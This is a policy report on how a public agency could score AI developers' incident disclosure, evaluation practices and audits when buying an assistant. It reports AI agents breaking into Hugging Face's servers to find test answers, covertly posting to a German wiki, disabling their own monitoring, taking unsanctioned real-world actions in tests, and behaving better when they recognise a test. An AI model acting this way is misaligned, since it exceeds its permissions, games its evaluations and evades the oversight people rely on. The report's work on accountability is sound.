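A developer with one known incident and a developer with 30 can both answer these questions, and the second doesn't lose points just for disclosing more. The questions also fit the law on self-cleaning, as long as a public buyer limits them to the models on offer and their predecessors.

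If officials scored the first question only on how short detection times were, they would discourage developers from looking for past incidents. A developer that goes back through old logs will find old incidents, and each one will lengthen its average detection time. OpenAI found some of its June cases after it had widened its monitoring. It would be fairer to give credit for incidents that a developer found through its own review, and to deduct points if staff saw warning signs and nobody acted.

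A poor answer to the second question is harder to excuse, because a developer controls how quickly it passes on what it knows. It may also have made promises about this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The agency could ask for that section and compare the developer's dates with it.

The questions don't completely solve the disclosure problem, since an agency can't score a developer on an incident nobody knows about. If a developer reports no incidents, the agency should ask how it looks for them and what share of its agents' activity it monitors. "We review all internal agent activity and found two minor cases" is a better answer than "we are not aware of any incidents".

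### Two cases from OpenAI's record

The table applies the five questions to the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki case, using public information. Each answer earns two points if good, one if partly good, and none if poor or missing.

| Question | Hugging Face break-in | Points | German wiki | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | First signs in late May, alert on 19 July | 0 | Began in mid-May, detection date unclear | 0 |
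| Notification | Within about a day of making the connection | 2 | No known notice to the wiki's owner | 0 |
| Cause | Detailed account and a separate outside investigation | 2 | General explanation of similar behaviour | 1 |
| Fix | Many changes, but later trouble with monitoring | 1 | Broader safeguards and a new disclosure policy | 1 |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face revealed the attack, OpenAI its own role | 1 | Outside researchers | 0 |
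| Total | | 6 | | 2 |

In the Hugging Face case, detection was the weakest part of OpenAI's response. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later. Measured from late May, detection took nearly eight weeks. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could fairly reply that the early signs are easier to interpret now, but a developer should have a way to report such signs to the people who can stop a test.

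OpenAI did much better once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July, and by the next day it had told Hugging Face and the public. In its August report, OpenAI explained that agents that couldn't solve a task legitimately had kept going and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report.

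The company's changes included isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and monitoring its agents more closely. But Boone notes that in October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring. Public reports don't make clear whether the new safeguards were fully in place by then, so a score of one point seems fair.

The wiki case looks worse, though it seems to have done less damage. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The company had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI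 agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

OpenAI explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This has some logic, since researchers may learn little from the tenth example of the same behaviour. But the earlier cases had not affected the wiki's owner and users, who had their own reasons to want to know about this one. Similarly, an agency that buys an assistant would want to know if it misused the agency's files, even if researchers had already seen that kind of misuse.

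Outside pressure led OpenAI to publish *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with its first six reports. The fix earns a point, but a voluntary policy adopted after a public embarrassment is weaker evidence than a record of early disclosure.

Other officials might mark the answers differently, but they would probably still rank the break-in above the wiki, so the same company's score depends heavily on which incident it describes. OpenAI would sensibly pick the break-in, on which it has published a full technical report. The agency should therefore choose at least one incident from the public record and let the developer choose another. It should also check for repeated incidents, because a developer can write an excellent report after every break-in without fixing the cause.

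Resellers would have to get most of these dates from the developer, and the small software firm may not get a reply. If the agency gives no points for missing dates, it will partly be scoring how much influence each reseller has with its developer. The agency could avoid some of this by sending the questions to each developer directly and using the same answers for every bidder that offers that developer's model.

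## Questions about evaluation practices

Developers test their models partly to find dangerous behaviour before it causes an incident. Buyers can use an RFQ to ask what a developer tests, when, and how much it lets outsiders see. Good answers show that outsiders can examine the developer, but not that its models are safe.

### What developers test

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker or on its own. Testers choose tasks that resemble steps in a real attack, such as breaking into a simulated network, and give the model tools and several attempts. They often switch off the model's safeguards first, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. Then they compare its score with human experts' scores or with a threshold in the developer's safety framework.

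A low score is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, and a very high score can leave them unable to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before deployment. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not determine an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

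Conduct tests, which developers call alignment evaluations, look for bad behaviour that nobody requested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking as examples. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which weakens conduct tests more than capability tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and says the problem may be more common than the company believes.

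Safeguard tests attack the protections around a model, such as its refusals, the filters on its answers and the monitoring of its actions. They matter most to the state agency, because its staff would use the assistant with those protections switched on.

Developers usually summarise all this in a model card, also called a system card, when they release a major model. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it uses its test results to argue how dangerous its models are overall.

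### Where practices differ

One difference is when outsiders test a model. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during development, long before a final test would have. Apollo is an evaluator and gains from wider access, but the example supports its argument.

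A state agency could reasonably ask when a developer first tests the kind of model it would supply. The developer's internal use of a model has a weaker legal link to the agency's purchase, but it still matters to the agency because bad behavior learned in training can carry over into the product.

The version tested also matters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. An agency shouldn't expect anything like that rate from an office assistant with its safeguards on.

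A test that finds no misbehavior can also mislead. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, a test of 43 independent runs has about a 65% chance of finding no misbehavior. But if each of the agency's 20,000 staff gave that model one task a day, it would misbehave about 200 times a day. A buyer therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran a test as well as whether the model passed.

Developers also differ in what they do after a bad result. They can delay the model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or decide that the test was flawed. Outsiders rarely learn which they chose. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gives one public example in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), noting that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents.

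### What outsiders get to see

Governments do some external evaluation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AISI has tested models from several leading developers on a similar voluntary basis. The full terms of these agreements don't appear to be public, and many of the results aren't either. A developer could therefore truthfully tell the agency that CAISI had tested its model without the agency learning what CAISI found.

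Private evaluators tend to publish more about their terms, and those terms vary a lot even with the same developer. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text.

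Anthropic offered much more in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks there reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

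| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days with the model, plus scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the text |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like, for six people | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
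| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks on site, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Apollo's team alone amounts to 24 person-months of work, far more than anyone could do in 10 business days. Yet a developer with any of the five arrangements could answer "yes" to "Do outsiders evaluate your models?"

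OpenAI's programme also gives assessors less access than the company had led people to expect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about their access. A buyer should therefore ask for an arrangement's terms instead of relying on its announcement.

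Redaction can remove a lot even when the developer has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers can't check it. They do know how much is missing, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether important findings depended on it. Apollo negotiated a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. This right may be more useful to a buyer than a few extra weeks of access, since it helps officials judge how far to rely on a report.

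An evaluator's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. But one of its chosen evaluators is Accenture, a large integrator of the kind that might bid for the agency's contract. If an evaluator also sells products built on the developer's models, the agency should ask how the evaluator keeps those sales separate from its evaluations.

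### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google and Meta have allowed some outside examination of models they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which both companies took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI but not xAI. METR studied whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start running without permission, beyond their developers' control.

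Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors. xAI offers less reassurance than the other two because in 2025 it dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

The main Chinese developers don't appear to have embedded evaluators either, but many of them release open-weight models, which outsiders can test without the developer's permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is a US government body with a mandate to support American AI companies, so a buyer might want someone else to repeat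 the test, which is possible because the weights are public.

Outsiders can examine DeepSeek's open-weight model quite thoroughly while learning little about how DeepSeek trains, tests or uses it. At a closed developer, an embedded evaluator can see much of the company's practice but publish only part of what they see. A question that gave points only for embedded evaluators would ignore the value of open weights, but giving full points for open weights would reward developers even if they had done no safety testing of their own.

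### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report is one of the most detailed public arguments by any developer that its models are safe enough. To show that the risk from misalignment is low, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from what remains. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.)

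Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

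The review was fairly light, since the researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR got employee-like access. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the organisation had also received written answers and interviewed staff. More access might have resolved some of the researchers' doubts or raised new ones. Even so, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the researchers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

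METR's other 2026 reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence that the model wasn't capable enough. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

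Marking Anthropic down for these reviews would be a mistake, since most developers have avoided similar criticism only because no outsider has published a review of a comparable internal document. The reviews also did some good. METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report in response, and officials can now read a more sceptical account than the developer's own.

But the agency shouldn't treat these reviews as a safety certificate either. If a review finds a model safe mainly because it isn't very capable, that finding may not apply to the next model. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A finding about July's models would be weak evidence about an update that reaches the agency's staff in the second year of the contract.

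The agency cannot instead require a passing grade on an agreed test of alignment, because no such test exists. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. For now, the agency can at most use the qualification stage to reward a developer's willingness to let competent outsiders look for problems and publish what they find.

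### Asking for a fixed format

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses what to report. STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, could help. It sets out what a developer should report about a test for chemical or biological dangers, including why the test is relevant to a real threat, how the testers scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how humans performed, and how the developer interpreted the result.

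The other standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in external evaluations. This complements STREAM, which covers the content of a result.

A public buyer would generally have to accept equivalents to either standard, and the agency's five officials couldn't judge a full STREAM report on a bioweapons test anyway. They could borrow the idea and ask for one page on each major test, with the same headings for every developer:

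- the model version, the date, and whether the safeguards were on
- who ran the test, who paid, and what access they had
- the number of runs and the result, with a human score for comparison if there is one
- the result that would have stopped or delayed the release, and when the developer chose it
- what the developer changed afterwards

The fourth heading is probably the most revealing, because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can always pass. Officials without technical training can compare the date the threshold was set with the date of the score, even if they can't tell whether the threshold was sensible.

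### Four questions

The agency could ask these questions about the latest released model of the kind each supplier would provide:

1. When did you first test this model for dangerous capabilities and for its own conduct, and when did your staff first use it? Evidence would be a dated list that runs from early training to release. A system card helps, but it often describes the tests without showing when they happened.
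2. Who outside your company tested the model or reviewed your safety case, which version did they see, and for how long? The best evidence is a document that the evaluator wrote and published itself. If the evaluator is a government body that doesn't publish, a letter confirming the dates and scope would do.
3. What could those outsiders publish, and what did you remove or ask them to change? Evidence would be the publication terms from the agreement, along with the evaluator's own statement about redactions. A developer's assurance that it made "no significant changes" is worth much less.
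4. Which test result most recently made you delay, restrict or change a model, and what happened when you tested it again? Evidence would be a dated record of the result, the decision and the second test, which the agency could read in confidence.

Almost every large developer could answer the first question in some form, but the second and third would separate developers more. As of late 2026, Anthropic would probably do best on those two, and OpenAI's answers would improve once its assessors publish. Google and Meta could point to METR's pilot. xAI and DeepSeek would have less to offer, although DeepSeek could cite tests that outsiders have run on its open models.

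Small developers would struggle with the second question even if their safety practices were good, because they may ask for a review and not get one. Specialist evaluators have few staff, and METR alone has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta this year. The agency could give a small developer in this position some credit for publishing its test methods and offering access to any qualified evaluator who asks.

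Answers to the fourth question are the hardest to fake but also the easiest to misread. A developer that can't name a bad result may have very safe models, or its tests may be too easy. Officials should ask how difficult the tests were before giving the developer any points. A developer that describes a failed test, a three-week delay and a better second result has shown that its testing can change a decision. It may still have missed a more serious flaw, which no answer on the questionnaire could rule out.

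## Checking the answers

A supplier that wants a contract has a reason to make its safety record look good, so the buyer has to decide how much proof to demand. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that signed statements alone are unreliable. But outside checks are expensive and unpopular with suppliers, and in July 2026 the US Defense Department suspended its plan to require them of about 80,000 companies. Buyers of AI also have no agreed standard for checking most safety answers and no official list of auditors who could check them.

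### Four levels of proof

If a developer writes, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before our staff began using it," a buyer could ask for any of four levels of proof.

Attestation is the cheapest check. An executive signs a statement that the developer's answers are true, which deters developers that know an answer is false and don't want to risk lying. It doesn't catch a false answer that the executive believes, for example because nobody told them that the safety tests ran late.

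When supporting documents are required, the developer also sends dated test records and the date its staff first got access. An official can then spot any test run after that date. But the developer chooses what to send, and a developer that tested late might send only its final report.

In independent verification, a qualified outsider compares the developer's test logs with its access logs and interviews the people who ran the tests. This can reveal where the paperwork differs from what happened, but only on questions within the scope the developer agreed to.

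Finally, the buyer can run its own checks. The state agency's IT security officials could check whether the assistant leaks case files, but they would learn little from a developer's training logs. A federal body such as CAISI has more expertise. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and has added others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But these agreements are voluntary, and a state agency has no obvious way to order a test.

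The US Defense Department has graded proof of cybersecurity in a similar way. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes three grades of confidence: low for a supplier's self-assessment, medium for an official review of its security plan plus an interview, and high for an on-site check. The department estimated that a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. The other costs and the delays in this table are rough judgements.

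| Level | Cost | Delay | Who is liable for a false answer | What it catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The supplier's time | Almost none | The supplier, sometimes the signatory | Claims a supplier won't risk making |
| Documents | Officials' reading time | Days to weeks | The supplier | Claims without records, dates that don't fit |
| Independent verification | About $37,000 a year in defence cybersecurity, unknown for AI | Months, unless already done | The supplier, and the verifier for dishonest or careless work | Gaps between records and practice, within the agreed scope |
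| Buyer's inspection | Specialist staff | Weeks to months | The supplier for what it hid | Faults in whatever the buyer can test |

The state agency's RFQ is open for only four weeks, so the agency can't commission an outside check of each developer. It can only use checks that others have already finished.

### Who pays for a false answer

US federal suppliers that knowingly lie to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Many states have similar laws. The threat is strongest for the supplier that wins the contract, because a supplier that lied but lost the bid has usually received no money.

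According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts defence contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

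The government could pursue that case because the company had reported a specific number that someone else could recalculate. The case also suggests that a verifier should send its findings to the buyer as well as the supplier, since MORSECORP left its wrong score on file for 11 months after learning the right one.

Answers from resellers are harder to check. A reseller can sign a statement that a developer's tests were thorough "to the best of our knowledge" without having asked the developer anything, and it would be hard to show that the reseller knowingly lied. The agency should therefore ask the developer to sign any statement about the developer's own conduct. If the developer refuses, officials can treat the answer as unsupported.

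### What happened when officials checked defence contractors

The Defense Department at first let suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found they were not meeting many required controls, including some of the most basic. The sample was small, but the result led the department to introduce the three grades of confidence.

Later checks also found problems. Schoemaker cites a 2022 department report on audits of 117 suppliers that found hundreds of unmet requirements. This could still be a low failure rate, because the standard contains 110 requirements. Full audits of 117 suppliers would involve 12,870 checks, and even 900 failures would be only 7% of them.

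A survey of 300 defence suppliers in the same year found much worse results. In their self-assessments, 70% claimed to comply, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Since 210 suppliers claimed compliance and only 39 achieved it, at least 171 of the 210 claims (81%) were wrong. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and benefits from alarming results, apparently sponsored the survey. Both figures also seem to come from the suppliers themselves, so the survey checks their answers against each other rather than against outside evidence.

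More recent surveys suggest that the gap persists. In an October 2025 CyberSheath report, only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit. In August 2026, Kovacs (2026) summed up new surveys by CyberSheath and Kiteworks, both security vendors, in the headline *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*.

These figures don't give an error rate for AI developers. Many defence suppliers are small firms that may misunderstand a long technical standard, while a frontier developer has lawyers to review what it signs. Those lawyers probably make outright false answers rarer but carefully vague ones more common. Still, the defence figures are a good reason not to base a shortlist on attestations alone.

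### The rise and suspension of CMMC

The department responded to unreliable self-assessments with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). An early version would have required most suppliers to pass an on-site check before bidding, making certification close to a qualification stage.

Suppliers objected to the cost and paperwork. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid for government contracts, which he thought was the government's job. After 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It expected the remaining certifications to add about $1.8 billion a year to assessment costs, excluding the cost of fixing security problems.

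The department then introduced the scheme in phases. In the first phase, companies could assess themselves. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required most companies that handle sensitive unclassified information to have a certified assessor check them against the 110 requirements. Poireault (2026) reports in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that the department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. The department said that the scheme had "created prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

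There may have been another reason. Dave Schroeder, a security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought too few contractors would have been ready by November. The 1% figure supports his view, although contractors who don't feel "fully prepared" may still pass.

The department ordered a 60-day review and returned to self-assessments and selected government checks in the meantime. By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps through a request for information, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department does not appear to have set a date for restarting the second phase. The first phase and the existing duties to protect data remain in force (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors in a survey by Redspin,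 a cybersecurity assessor, already had certification or were still working towards it, though contractors that answer such a survey are probably keener on certification than average.

The cost objection would be much weaker for AI safety. Suppose verifying an AI developer cost $370,000 a year, ten times as much as a CMMC certification. Verifying all twelve developers that kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework would then cost about $4.4 million, less than 0.3% of the extra cost expected for CMMC. Even if it cost several million dollars per developer, the largest ones could easily afford it. But AI safety lacks the published list of requirements and the trained assessors that CMMC had.

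FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, offers a way round Kendall's objection. An outside assessor examines a cloud service and reports to both the company and the government, but the government decides whether to approve it. Schoemaker thinks this approach could suit AI because the assessor would look at one product instead of a whole company. That works for the assistant's data security, but less well for questions about a developer's framework and incident handling, which concern the company.

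### The secure-software form

From 2024, companies selling software to federal agencies also had to sign a form attesting that they followed secure development practices, such as protecting the systems they build software on and checking code for vulnerabilities. A senior executive or an authorised representative had to sign, and a knowingly false statement could be a crime. Companies could instead send an assessment by an approved outside assessor.

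In January 2026 the White House budget office reportedly withdrew the government-wide requirement as too burdensome and let each agency decide what proof it needed. No public study seems to have compared the signed forms with what companies did, so it is unclear whether the form improved anything.

### Which AI safety answers can anyone check?

Some AI safety answers are surprisingly easy to check, and others are beyond everybody at the moment:

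| Answer | Who could check it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We have changed our framework twice this year" | The agency | Compare the published versions |
| "We told the victim within a day" | The agency | Ask the victim |
| "An outside evaluator had the model for 10 days" | The agency | Ask the evaluator |
| "We tested the model before staff used it" | An outsider with access to internal records | Compare test logs with access logs |
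| "We monitor 95% of our agents' activity" | An outsider with access to internal records | Sample the activity and look for matching monitoring records |
| "Our safeguards are adequate" | Nobody, to an agreed standard | Experts can offer an opinion |

Each of the agency's own checks would take little more than an email or a phone call, like Canada's calls to customers of the suppliers on its list. The agency wouldn't need to check every answer. Suppose each supplier answers 13 questions (four on its framework, five on one incident and four on evaluations), and one of them gives three false answers. If officials pick one of that supplier's answers at random and can check it properly, they have a 23% chance of catching a false one. If they pick three, the chance rises to 58%. Checking three from each of five suppliers would mean 15 checks, which five officials could do in a few days.

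Officials can't properly check answers about a developer's internal records, so a supplier could learn to make its boldest claims about them. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to test such claims, but its job isn't to check answers on a state agency's form.

### California's new laws on verifiers and auditors

California may eventually provide official checkers. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use, and the state must have a procedure for suspending verifiers that mislead it or have conflicts of interest.

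The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. It also lets each applicant propose its own methods, so two developers could both pass an official verifier's review after very different tests. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but the final law has neither. Those standards would have been useful for an RFQ because a buyer could have made the minimum a pass/fail question and given points for the advanced standard.

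The other law covers auditors more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell "covered" audits, meaning audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules. The auditor gives its signed report to the company it audited, so a buyer would have to ask that company for a copy.

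The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running the scheme under a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

On 18 September Newsom moved the deadlines forward in Executive Order N-9-26. The State of California must now publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and carry out the auditor provisions from 1 December 2027. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether the law should:

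- make large developers host official verifiers in their labs for periodic audits
- require independent verification of their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover more losses of control

The second idea would help buyers most, because an official verifier would have checked many of the answers before any RFQ went out. But the order required the recommendations to be sent to the governor's office, not published, and developers would have no new duties unless the legislature changed the law. An agency buying in early 2027 can't rely on any of this, but it could ask developers to promise that they will accept an official verifier once one exists.

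### The White House Accord

Federal promises have earlier deadlines but less legal force. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

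The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company promised | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| A team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
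| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. If the state agency issued its RFQ in January 2027, all six companies might truthfully answer that they had an outside auditor even though none had a report to show. The agency should instead ask what the auditor is examining, when it will finish and whether customers can read the result.

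The minimum standards could be more useful, since an auditor needs something to audit against. But they are internal, so each company could set its own, and a lenient standard would be easier to meet.

### When the developer pays its auditor

The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN adds that good auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work. The problem is real, though both writers' firms sell audits and would benefit from rules that favour established companies.

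Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in that group falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants polluted less. The study can't show which change to the audits mattered most. AI auditors might behave better than the Gujarat auditors because they have international reputations to protect, or worse because nobody can repeat their work with a simple measurement.

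California's rules deal with only part of this. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the developer, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. But a developer can still choose its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

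Working for free doesn't remove the pressure either. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model.

Public buyers could solve some of this by paying together. If the 600 or so members of the GovAI Coalition split the cost of a $1 million audit (an invented price), each would pay less than $1,700. They could then choose the auditor, set the scope and receive the full report. The developer would still have to give the auditor access, but it would be more likely to agree for 600 customers than for one.

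Until something like that exists, the agency can ask who chose the auditor, who paid, what else the auditor sells to the developer, and what the audit left out. An audit deserves much less weight if the auditor helped design the safeguards it checks.

### How long an answer stays true

Even a well-checked answer can go out of date quickly. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September. At that pace, a developer on a two-year standing supplier list would sell about eight models in that time, and officials would have examined only the first.

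Suppose the list has five developers, each of which releases a model every three months, and one full review takes five officials two days:

| Rule | Full reviews in two years | Officials' working days | Share of time the newest model is the one reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing expires after two years | 5 | 50 | 13% |
| Listing expires after one year | 10 | 100 | 25% |
| Developer re-qualifies at each major release | 40 | 400 | 100%, if staff wait for the review |
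| Two-year listing with a duty to report changes | 5, plus any that a report triggers | 50 or more | At least 13% |

Re-qualifying at every release, which looks like the safest option, would take eight times as much work as the two-year listing. If each review took six weeks, staff would also spend nearly half of every three-month period waiting for a model that the developer's other customers already had. That delay could be harmful if the new model fixed a security flaw.

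It also isn't obvious what counts as a "major" release. The developer picks the version numbers, and it could avoid a review by calling a large upgrade 5.1 instead of 6. The rule would work better if it depended on events such as these:

- the model reaches a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework
- the developer weakens or removes a safeguard
- the product gains a new power, such as sending emails without approval
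- a serious incident involves the model or a close relative

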